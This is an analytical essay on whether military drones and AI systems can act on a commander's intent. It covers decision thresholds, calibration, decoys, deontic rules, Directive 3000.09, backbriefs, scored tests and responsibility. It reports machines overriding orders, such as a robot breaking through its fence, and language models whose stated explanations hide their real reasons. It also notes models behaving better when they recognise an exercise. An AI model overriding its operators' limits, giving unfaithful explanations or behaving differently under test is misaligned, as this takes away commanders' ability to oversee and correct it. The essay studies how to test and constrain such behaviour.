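Suppose acting on a correct reading of the situation gains 1, acting on a wrong one costs *L*, and waiting is worth *v*. If *p* is the probability that the reading is correct, acting is better when

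$$p-(1-p)L>v,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{v+L}{1+L}$$

With *v* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.65 if a mistake loses as much as a success gains (*L* = 1), and 0.93 if it loses nine times as much.

The thresholds of 5 and 40 percent in the original bridge example follow from the same rule if waiting is worth nothing. Moving one of the three drones gained 19 units if the threat was real (20 for averting the attack, minus 1 for moving) and lost 1 if it wasn't, so *L* was 1/19. Halting the convoy gained 12 if the threat was real and lost 8 if it wasn't, so *L* was 2/3.

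Now suppose the enemy has shot down two of the drones. The survivor sees vehicles leave the north road in the direction of the ford, which the staff had thought the enemy would use with probability 0.3. Assume that vehicles turn off like this 90 percent of the time when the enemy means to use the ford, and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. The probability that the enemy is heading for the ford is then

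$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1}\approx0.79$$

If the system acts, it follows the vehicles and stops watching the road. If that is a mistake, the enemy may come down the road unseen. How much this matters depends on who else is watching the road.

| Situation | *v* | *L* | Threshold | At 0.79, the drone should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link works; a patrol also watches the road | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | Ask |
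| Link jammed; a patrol also watches the road | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | Follow the vehicles |
| Link jammed; nobody else watches the road | 0.3 | 9 | 0.93 | Stay and keep looking |

Waiting is worth more while the link works, because the drone can use the time to ask. Jamming removes that option and so lowers the threshold. The U.S. Army similarly expects subordinates to call first if they can and act if they can't. The value of waiting also falls as time runs out. In the second row, if the enemy is so close that a warning would be useless after any further delay, *v* drops to zero and the threshold drops to 0.50.

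The drone's camera shows the same picture in all three rows, so the right action again depends on local knowledge. A real system would also have to re-estimate *v* as its confidence changed, because a second look is worth little when the drone is already almost certain.

### When confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the drone's confidence is well calibrated, which means that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. Suppose it reports 95 percent but is right only 70 percent of the time. With *L* = 9, it will act because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.93. The average result is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0, compared with 0.3 for waiting. With *L* = 1, the same overconfident drone averages 0.4, slightly better than waiting. Overconfidence does the most damage where mistakes are most harmful, which is where the commander was relying on a high threshold for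 protection.

An underconfident drone that reports 60 percent confidence when it is right 95 percent of the time will keep circling over the empty road.

Engineers can measure calibration in tests and correct it, but the correction may fail when conditions change. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested neural networks on data that differed more and more from their training data. The networks' confidence became less reliable as the difference grew, with every estimation method the researchers tried, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee that a network would stay well calibrated on unfamiliar data. Combining several separately trained networks generally worked best but did not remove the problem.

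Bad weather alone can cause trouble for uncrewed vessels, whose software still struggles to distinguish whitecaps from real obstacles, according to Shephard Media. It reports that humans intervene on the U.S. Navy's vessels once every four days, counting interventions caused by bad weather, rather than once every 12.

This is a problem for any machine that is supposed to depart from its plan, because a situation that makes the plan unworkable is also likely to differ from the training data. Engineers could lower the drone's stated confidence whenever a novelty detector raises an alarm. But the Monopoly agent missed 25 to 68 percent of the hard changes, and this method would not have lowered its confidence after those. High confidence about what the camera shows also doesn't correct goal misgeneralization, where the drone has learned the wrong goal.

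### Changes the enemy stages

A machine that responds to changes gives the enemy a reason to fake them. The underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay retreated whenever it detected sonar pings and came back when they stopped. An enemy who knew this could interrupt a mine survey for as long as they liked by towing a sonar behind a fishing boat.

At the bridge, the enemy could send a few trucks towards the ford to draw the drone away, then come down the north road. Suppose it does this half the time when it plans to use the road. Vehicles would then turn off in 50 percent of those cases instead of 10 percent, and the same sighting would imply a probability of

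$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5}\approx0.44$$

That is below even the 0.65 threshold. A drone whose software still assumes 10 percent will calculate 0.79, follow the trucks and leave the road open. If engineers update the assumption, the drone will stay, but it will also stay when a real column heads for the ford, so the enemy benefits from feints either way.

A partial remedy is to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The enemy can easily spare a few trucks, but a whole column of armoured vehicles at the ford is a large part of the force it would need on the road. If the airspace allows, the drone could also climb until it can see both routes, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. People fall for staged distractions too. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) notes that an enemy may distract an operator with an unrelated event so that the operator stops monitoring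 the drones properly.

### Departing from an order for the commander's sake

Leaving the north road is disobedience, but the commander would presumably want it. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience, and the usual example is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) presents a five-step version for machines, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone. The agent keeps a standing objective, such as the handler's safety. It works out the immediate objective from the instruction, infers how the person plans to carry it out, and checks whether the plan is consistent with both objectives. If there is a conflict, the agent suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

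Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had already developed a procedure by which a robot could reject a command and explain why. Mirsky acknowledges that it accounted for competing goals and the likely consequences of obeying, but puts more weight on the plan behind the command. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot use, and immediately propose another route. A drone would likewise need to recognise when an order it can safely follow no longer leads to what the commander wants.

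*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the relationship as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and emphasises that the follower needs a model of what the human intends and knows. The drone at the bridge has a good case for leaving the road because it has seen the column and the platoon leader hasn't. Its case would be much weaker if the platoon leader might want it there for a reason it doesn't know about, such as letting the enemy see drones over that road.

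Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested agents that depart from their instructions when following them would break a standing rule. In one simulation, five drones had to reach assigned destinations while avoiding ten danger zones that disappeared and reappeared elsewhere. One type of agent ignored the zones. Another stopped and waited for a new command if it ran into a conflict with the rule. An adaptive type checked each move before making it. If the move would enter a zone, the agent instead took the permitted step that left it closest to its destination.

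The agents that took account of the rule never broke it, and they tried to reach the user's goals where feasible, though not always by the expected route. The simulation made this easier, since zones never appeared on top of a drone or surrounded one. These agents depart from an order only when following it would break a rule. The order to watch the north road breaks no rule, so they would keep watching it.

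Mirsky's scale of disobedience also includes breaking constraints, which armed forces could not accept. For example, a warehouse robot with a high level of autonomy might break through the fence around it to move explosives away from a fire. Disciplined initiative does not permit this. If a drone flew into the neighbouring unit's airspace to follow the column, friendly artillery might shoot it down, or it might bring down a friendly aircraft it had no information about.

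According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents depart from an operator's commands only when the operator is out of reach, and then only within the operator's intent. Aha would also like agents to be able to object while the operator is available, for example when they have information the operator lacks. But he calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's new goals will remain consistent with the commander's intent. Such guarantees are hard to give because goal reasoning is useful in situations that nobody predicted.

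## Limits on discretion and checks before release

Nobody can foresee every goal a machine might choose for itself, but a commander can limit how far it goes in pursuing one. Lieutenants may be free to choose their methods, but they must still stay within a boundary on the map and follow rules about when to open fire. A machine needs similar limits, and someone has to test before launch whether it behaves sensibly within them.

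### Four limits at the bridge

A commander can limit where a machine goes, when it acts alone, what it looks for or attacks, and which actions it takes. Suppose the ford is 3 km from the bridge, well away from the north road and in open airspace, and jamming has cut the link.

| Limit | Version that keeps a drone from the ford | Version that lets it go |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within 500 metres of the north road | Stay within 5 km of the bridge and out of the neighbouring unit's airspace |
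| Time | Hold position until 06:00 | Leave the road when necessary, and return to base by 06:15 |
| Target type | Report vehicles on the north road | Report any vehicles that could reach the crossing |
| Action | Watch and report | Watch, report and choose a new watch position |

One narrow limit is enough to make the move impossible or useless. The target list doesn't forbid the flight, but a drone would have nothing to report at the ford. If a staff sets the four limits independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of leaving room for a move that turns out to be necessary, all four leave room only 41 percent of the time. The officer who writes a narrow limit may see it as harmless caution.

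Wide limits also give an enemy more room to lure the drone away. How wide they should be depends on the worst thing the machine could do inside them. An unarmed drone might leave the road unwatched or get shot down, while an armed one might also kill the wrong people. A commander can therefore give the same aircraft generous limits on movement and very strict ones on weapons. Software should enforce the strict ones as hard limits rather than as penalties, since a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty.

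### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

Rules of engagement mostly tell soldiers what they must, may and must not do. Logicians call reasoning about such rules deontic, and they have formal languages for it. A simplified set for the bridge might be:

```
D1  obliged:    watch the north road (by default)
D2  permitted:  drone 3 may choose another watch area
                if the link has been down for two minutes
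D3  forbidden:  enter the neighbouring unit's airspace
D4  forbidden:  use weapons
priority:       D3 and D4 over D2; D2 over D1
```

If the ford is in open airspace, drone 3 may leave the road after two minutes of jamming. If the ford is in the neighbour's airspace, D3 takes priority and the drone has to look from the boundary. Without the words "by default", D1 would contradict D2.

D2 permits drone 3 to leave but doesn't require it to, so the drone could stay over an empty road all night without breaking a rule. The U.S. Army's version of disciplined initiative is stricter, since it obliges a subordinate to act when the order no longer serves the intent. The staff also has to decide whether a drone may do things the rules don't mention. Landing on a roof to save battery is presumably fine, but nobody would want firing a missile to be allowed by default.

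DARPA's CODORD programme aims to make such rules cheaper to write. DARPA's *Teaching AI* (2024) announced it as a way to translate human intent, laws, policies and norms into logical languages that an AI can use. Benjamin Grosof (2024), in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, lists compliance with commander's intent among its purposes. Software that reasons with deontic rules already exists, but specialists with years of training have to write the rules by hand. Grosof says this often costs thousands of dollars per sentence, and that it takes days to months of work to get the rules free of bugs.

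Under CODORD, software would draft the logic from ordinary English and people would revise it. DARPA's call for proposals set targets for a two-year programme with a planned start in February 2025. By the end, software should generate 80 percent of the logical sentences, up from none, and the rules should answer test questions at least as correctly as hand-written ones. RTX (2025) announced that its BBN subsidiary had won a contract to build one such system. No results seem to have been published yet.

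Grosof's example shows why the revision step matters. In English, a colonel permits a major to air-drop equipment packages if an operation called Blue Falcon is approved. The logical version also confines the drop to a numbered map sector, which is not in the English sentence. The sector may have come from elsewhere in the order, but if it was a mistake, the software would still enforce it, and the major's aircraft would not drop equipment anywhere else.

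DARPA wants the reasoning to be more than 99 percent accurate, which is realistic for logic. That figure covers only whether conclusions follow from the rules, and a commander also needs the rules to be right. If each of 50 rules has a 98 percent chance of matching what its author meant, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 match is only about 36 percent.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions." If the weapon can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

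When jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only break off the engagement. This is nearly the opposite of the standard for soldiers, who are supposed to act in a similar position. The difference is reasonable, because a wrong attack is irreversible and a missed one often isn't. The directive also counts civilian damage as part of an "unintended engagement" when the damage exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This is an unusual use of intent, because it limits harm without requiring the weapon to understand the purpose of the operation.

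None of this applies to the drones at the bridge, because the directive exempts unarmed platforms. Yet their report might lead to an artillery strike on whatever is at the ford. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. On that view, a surveillance drone's software might need much closer review if it fed data to such a system.

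The directive requires tests to show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and developers must show that they can reprogram the system quickly. After the first operational tests, any change to the software requires new tests to make sure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. But the directive doesn't specifically call for a test in which the order becomes obsolete and the system has to work out what the commander would want.

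Most new types of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and non-lethal systems that target equipment without using physical force. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

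The directive's 2023 wording may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished it.

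Policies also aren't always followed. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

### Deciding in advance

Sometimes nobody can supervise a machine in real time, because it acts too fast, works too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or operates alongside hundreds of others. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an advance control directive for these cases. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

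A commander would prepare a directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would run the machine through many scenarios, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could judge each decision at a human pace. The signed directive would cover the machine's capabilities, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules and who is responsible for what. It would also record the commander's goals, values and willingness to accept risk. Afterwards, the machine would produce a record of what it did.

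This establishes responsibility well because a named person has studied the options and signed. It also forces commanders to think about inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. That question is much easier to settle in an office than to leave to the vessel.

Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations rarely cover what happens later. Devitt argues that machines are easier to limit than people, so some of their functions may be predictable enough for advance directives to work.

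A doctor or relative usually interprets a patient's directive and can see if it was written for another situation, but a jammed drone has no such interpreter. In Devitt's scheme, the machine compares its situation with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the action authorised for the one that matches. If nobody rehearsed meeting an enemy at the ford, the right response might be clear from the recorded goals, but the machine would have no authority to choose it.

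### Authority as a set of weights

Like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University argue that software has already shaped a strike by the time a human approves it. Their *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) proposes SYNTHComm, which would build the commander's authority into the software as constraints and weights that shape every decision leading to a strike.

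Annett and Giordano divide a machine's behaviour by how quickly it changes. Slow components include the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. Fast components are reactions to local events. A weighting function *W* then strengthens or weakens each component of the machine's own activity *A* to produce its actual behaviour *S*. In its simplest form, this would be

$$S(f)=W(f)\,A(f)$$

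where *f* is the frequency, or speed of change. A cautious commander would give the fast components less weight.

Suppose staying over the north road has a value of 6, all from slow-changing components, and following vehicles to the ford has a value of 10, all from fast-changing ones. If slow components have a weight of 1 and fast ones 0.5, the drone stays, because 6 exceeds 5. If the weight on fast components is 0.7, the drone follows the vehicles, because 7 exceeds 6. But it would also follow a few decoy trucks that looked the same, because the weight depends on how fast the behaviour changes, not on whether it serves the commander's purpose. The order to watch the road also changes slowly, so the filter would protect it as strongly as the purpose behind it, even after the order became obsolete.

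The broader objection is that any gap in the specification is also a gap in the encoded authority. Designers who forgot the ford when they wrote the rules will also forget it when they choose the weights. The gap may be harder to notice with weights, because they always produce some answer, while a missing rule might make the software stop. Legal constraints and rules of engagement must stay outside any such weighting. SYNTHComm provides for both constraints and weights, but the article reports no test of whether the combination works.

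Annett and Giordano are right that control has to start before the final decision, but their approach moves much of the commander's judgement into design and configuration, possibly long before anyone knows about the convoy. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop*, which also sets out SYNTHComm, warns that risk increases when human engagement weakens. An example of weak engagement would be a commander who inherits somebody else's weights and never looks at them.

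### What a backbrief can catch

A commander can ask a human subordinate for a backbrief before the subordinate leaves. A machine can also produce one, in seconds and in fluent military prose, but the backbrief may reveal little about what the machine will do.

Repeating a message catches simple errors. In 2004 Barenfanger and colleagues reported on hospital laboratories that asked people receiving test results by telephone to read them back. They found 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5 percent. A machine's readback should similarly expose a misheard call sign or a wrong time.

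Explanations are a less reliable check. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people received an AI's advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and solving law-school admission problems. They were more likely to accept the advice, right or wrong, when the AI explained it. The participants weren't commanders checking a plan, and direct evidence on military backbriefs is scarce. Still, a staff should not assume that a well-written restatement will help officers find mistakes.

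The system's restatement of the order, or backbrief, may also have little to do with its plan. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons. Those models are now old, but a similar gap between explanation and decision can easily arise in an orchestrator if one component writes the backbrief from the order while another plans the routes.

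Suppose 19 percent of plans contain a mistake. If the software writes the backbrief from the order, it will sound equally good either way, so hearing it leaves the chance of a mistake at 19 percent. If the software derives the backbrief from the plan, it might sound right for 95 percent of good plans and 20 percent of faulty ones. The chance of a mistake after a satisfactory backbrief is then

$$\frac{0.19\times0.20}{0.19\times0.20+0.81\times0.95}\approx0.05$$

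As they do with people, commanders can learn more from a backbrief by asking questions such as "What would make you leave the north road?" The software should answer by running the planner on different situations and reporting what the planner did, because a language model could easily invent a plausible answer.

### Rehearsals and incomplete orders

A simulated rehearsal shows what the machine does when the plan fails, which a description of the plan may not reveal. For example, the staff can move the enemy to a ford, cut the communications link and watch how the machine responds. They can also run hundreds of variations overnight. If 300 varied runs produce no serious failures, the staff can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious failures is below 1 percent.

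That confidence is justified only for situations like those in the simulator. A rehearsal cannot reveal a failure that depends on trees missing from the map or on a trick the staff hasn't thought of. A language model that recognises that it is in an exercise may also behave better than it would in the field.

Testers might also deliberately leave something out of the order, such as the deadline, the reason for watching the road, or the name of the ford when there are two. The system should ask about the missing item if the answer could change what it does, rather than make one up and carry on. If the communications link is down, it should take a cautious option and record the assumption it made.

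The test needs complete orders as well as incomplete ones. A machine that asks a question every time would get a perfect score on 25 incomplete orders, but if the test also included 25 complete orders, the machine would ask 25 unnecessary questions. Testers can remove only what somebody wrote down, so the test cannot easily cover assumptions that the whole staff shares without noticing.

### Logs that state a purpose

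An ordinary flight log records where a drone went. A log for checking intent would also record why, in a form that an investigator could compare with the order:

```
04:52       drone 3 leaves north road for ford
purpose     warn battalion before enemy reaches crossing
authority   D2 (link down since 04:49)
evidence    eight vehicles turned off north road
confidence  0.79 that enemy is heading for ford
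```

With such a log, reviewers can quickly spot an action that had no purpose or authority behind it. They can also more easily tell a misunderstanding from a bad sensor reading. If the log puts the enemy at the wrong ford, better maps may help. If it gives "save battery" as the purpose of leaving the road, the system probably misunderstood the commander's intent.

As with Turpin's models, the stated reason may not be the real one. Testers can check this in simulation by changing only the purpose. Suppose they tell drone 3 that the battalion has sent the convoy to another bridge. If the drone still flies to the ford, it was probably not going there to protect the convoy, even if the convoy appears in every entry in its log. This test takes more work than reading the log, and it has to happen before the mission, when the staff can still rerun the situation.

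### A scored test of intent

These checks mostly test for faults. They don't measure how well a machine carries out a particular commander's intent compared with a person, but Shattuck's experiment offers a way to do so. A fuller version of the experiment for machines could work as follows.

A commander writes a normal order. A separate team writes 30 disruptions, which the commander does not see until the order is finished. The commander then records a preferred response to each one. The machine and several human subordinates get the same order, the same reports and the same time to respond, with no link to the commander. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly proposes building trust in AI agents by observing how they perform when cut off from command and control.

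The team then reduces every response to a plain list of actions, so that the commander can't tell from the writing style which came from the machine. The commander gives 2 points to a response as good as the preferred one, 1 to a response that is worse but within the intent, and 0 to anything outside it. If the machine breaks a rule of engagement, it fails the whole test, whatever its other scores.

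The choice of disruptions matters as much as the scoring. The table shows what two very simple machines would get.

| Ten disruptions of each kind | Machine that never leaves its task | Machine that always leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The task no longer serves its purpose | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Something has changed, but the plan is still best | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The most useful move would break a rule | 10 of 20 | Fails the test |

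The machine that never leaves its task gets half the available points without using the commander's intent. In the bottom row it gets 1 point each time, because staying put is lawful but watching from the boundary would be better. Testers should report the three kinds separately, because a single total would make a machine that only follows orders look better than it is. Testing only obsolete tasks would do the same for a machine that only improvises.

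The commander's judgement needs checking too. The team could slip some responses in twice, a few weeks apart, and see whether the scores change. If the commander gives a different score the second time in a quarter of cases, small differences in score between the machine and the humans mean very little.

A convincing result would also need more data than Shattuck had. Suppose human responses are within the intent 45 percent of the time and the machine's 60 percent. Testers would need roughly 170 independent responses each from the humans and the machine to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeated runs of one program on the same disruption wouldn't be independent, so the test would need many disruptions and several commanders. Testers would also have to keep the disruptions secret and replace them after use, because a developer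 who had seen them could train a machine to pass.

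## Whether mission command can extend to machines

Some soldiers and scholars would deny that a machine was practising mission command even if it passed such a test and served commanders' purposes as well as good officers do. They regard mission command as a relationship between people who trust each other, can tell right from wrong and face the same dangers, and they think a machine can only be controlled. Others think a machine that reliably acts within a commander's intent gives the commander everything that matters.

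### Bunker's assessment

Military writers often hold that mission command belongs to people. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* attributes the strength of *Auftragstaktik* to relationships built on mutual trust, respect and knowledge of each other's abilities. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) calls command "the essential human task" in war, because it draws on qualities such as courage, empathy and morality.

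Robert Bunker, who taught at the U.S. Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, writes in the abstract of *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Small Wars Journal, 2020) that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use. Machines do not feel fear or camaraderie, and they do not understand honour or self-sacrifice.

Bunker nevertheless assessed the U.S. Army's seven principles one by one, and Viher (2020) explains his conclusions in a review of the paper. Bunker thought competence and risk acceptance could apply to machines because software can calculate them without emotion. A machine could share an understanding of a problem's logic, but not of its morality. It could follow the commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative only when the problem was mathematically well defined. He thought machines could not achieve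 mutual trust, because people build it emotionally through shared experience.

Bunker's argument is partly about ability. Computers had beaten people only in games with clear rules, such as chess, go and poker, while human ingenuity still won in complex situations like war. This was reasonable in 2020, but language models have since become good at many problems that nobody has defined mathematically. They still have relevant weaknesses, and the models in MA-Bench got only a third of the inferred judgements right, but they could overcome these. Bunker's argument about emotion and morality doesn't depend on ability, because a machine could outperform every officer without feeling anything.

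### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a standard often proposed for autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". Definitions of meaningful human control usually require a trained operator with the time and means to intervene, a predictable system and clear accountability. Hepworth and colleagues object that an enemy can jam the link the operator needs, that waiting for a person sacrifices speed, and that armed forces assign responsibility through command anyway. Under their alternative, the commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine decides how to act within them. (Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 in connection with advance control directives.)

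Their verdicts differ from Bunker's on four principles.

| Principle | Applies to machines? Bunker | Applies to machines? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
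| Mutual trust | No | No |

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine lacks a person's subjective understanding, but they think it can instead use a functional model of the mission, its objectives, its constraints and the commander's intent. Their disagreement with Bunker over shared understanding is therefore smaller than it looks, because Bunker's reservation concerns moral understanding, which their "yes" does not require. Even so, their "yes" is premature, since by their own account research on shared understanding has measured only the human side and nobody has properly defined the machine's.

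Both assessments also overstate a machine's ability to accept risk. A machine can estimate a risk, but accepting one means deciding that it is worth taking, usually on behalf of people who may get hurt, and then being accountable for the decision.

Soldiers already work under graded permissions that a commander could extend to machines. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* gives the example of weapons control status. Under "weapons tight", soldiers may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. These settings are useful for limiting a machine's freedom, but they do not convey intent, because the machine can follow them without knowing the purpose of the operation.

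### The casualty and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter evacuation too dangerous. The commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which suggests three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

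On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

In this illustration, Hepworth and colleagues decided what the vehicle would notice and how it would respond, so its success is not evidence that a real vehicle would do the same.

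It is also an easy case. On a one-hour journey, 5 percent is 3 minutes and 7 percent is 4 minutes 12 seconds, so the vehicle exceeds its limit by 72 seconds. The patient is stable, and the purpose of the journey never changes. In a harder case, the patient would deteriorate when the only fast route crossed open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The commander wants to save the patient and protect the others, but the order does not specify how much danger to the others is acceptable to get the patient there a few minutes sooner.

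In the story, Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing "directed mission constraints" once it loses contact. That is harmless when the limit is a 5 percent delay meant to trigger a conversation. As a general rule, though, it would let an enemy loosen a machine's limits by jamming its communications. Commanders therefore need to specify before the machine leaves which limits it may relax and which it must keep even if the mission fails.

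### Understanding, behaviour and reliance

People in this debate often mix up three questions: whether a machine understands the commander's intent, whether it behaves as if it did, and whether a commander may rely on it. Hepworth and colleagues give a good example of how the answers can differ. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers conclude that it has become attached to the sergeant.

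Soldiers may believe that a supply vehicle is loyal to their platoon when it is only following the sergeant. Their mistake makes no difference as long as the sergeant goes where the supplies are needed, but if the sergeant is carried away on a stretcher, the vehicle may follow with the platoon's ammunition. The reason for a machine's good behaviour therefore matters to a commander, even if the machine's inner life does not, because the reason helps to predict what the machine will do next. Tests in varied situations can reveal a good deal about that reason without establishing whether the machine understands anything.

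Several Australian and American military writers would accept machine subordinates on certain conditions. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* requires AI to interpret the commander's intent and explain its own intentions to the people and machines around it, both in time to be useful. It also advises against relying on machines that would fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That test is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. However, this result is little evidence of whether GPT-4.5 would act correctly on a commander's intent.

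In 2019, Mark McCallum proposed a more useful standard in The Forge, an Australian defence journal. Armed forces can trust their people partly because they train them, certify them for particular tasks and keep retesting them. He would treat machines similarly, using military aviation as a model, and would retest them if they kept learning in service. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) adds that machines with little human supervision need much more testing than those that work closely with people.

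### What trust adds

C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) reports that Ben Jensen of the Marine Corps University, speaking at a conference that year, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it could be reconciled with letting algorithms make more choices. The answer depends on what a commander needs trust for.

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian officers and reviewed related research. People trust each other partly because of loyalty, honesty and mutual obligation, but they trust machines mainly for being reliable, predictable and useful. They also forgive a machine's failures less readily than a person's. On one British exercise, a new digital system showed some friendly units in the wrong places. The staff started checking every position by radio and eventually went back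 to paper maps.

A commander who gives up on a machine after its first mistake could reject one that is better than a person. Suppose a lieutenant's departures from orders are right 60 percent of the time and a drone's are right 80 percent of the time. There is a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the drone makes a mistake within its first five departures. The commander would then go back to relying on the lieutenant, who is wrong twice as often.

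Commanders have some good reasons to be stricter with machines than with people. A lieutenant can explain a mistake and avoid it the next day, while a hundred drones with the same software may all repeat it. Neads and colleagues also note that digital systems tend to fail suddenly when they reach their limits. People can also trust machines too much. When they trust a system that recommends actions, their error rate tends to match the system's, which suggests they have stopped checking it.

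Experience with drones may make troops more willing to use them. Michael describes a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of American troops who direct air strikes and other fire support. They generally saw drones as riskier than crewed aircraft, but those who had worked more with drones were more likely to prefer them. The troops with more drone experience may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that experience changed their minds.

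Trust between people may also help less than its advocates think. In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders were not noticeably better at matching those commanders' intent, though the sample was small. One of the officers Neads and colleagues interviewed said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand". It would be unfair to compare machines with an ideal that human officers often do not achieve.

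A machine needs only some of what mutual trust gives a human subordinate. Trust can free a lieutenant to use initiative without fear of punishment, which a drone doesn't feel. A drone must still judge how far to believe the people and machines that send it reports, and the Australian Army Research Centre doubts that today's narrow AI can do this well.

Hill and Niemi (2017) raise a different objection in *The Trouble with Mission Command*. They think automation may favour more central control, because a junior officer has little chance to intervene usefully when a swarm coordinates itself at machine speed. They compare this with early musketry, which worked best when soldiers fired together and did not improvise. Their argument is plausible while communications work, but headquarters cannot direct a drone whose communications are jammed, and Hill and Niemi themselves list poor communications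 as a reason to delegate control.

### Who answers for a machine's initiative

Suppose a lieutenant leaves the north road to check the ford, and the enemy then comes down the road and attacks the convoy. An inquiry might blame the battalion commander for an unclear order and the lieutenant for poor judgement. If a drone makes the same move, the inquiry can examine the commander, the staff who gave it permission and the company that built it, but it cannot usefully blame the drone. Chomanski (2023) notes that almost everyone in the debate thinks it makes little sense to hold a machine responsible.

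The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody, whether its makers, its commander or the weapon itself, could properly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that dividing decisions among developers, operators and the machine obscures command responsibility.

The usual reply is that commanders are already responsible for both subordinates and weapons. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility for a robot's actions can be distributed through the military chain of command. Wood (2024) points out in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost every case it is obvious that a person decided to deploy the weapon.

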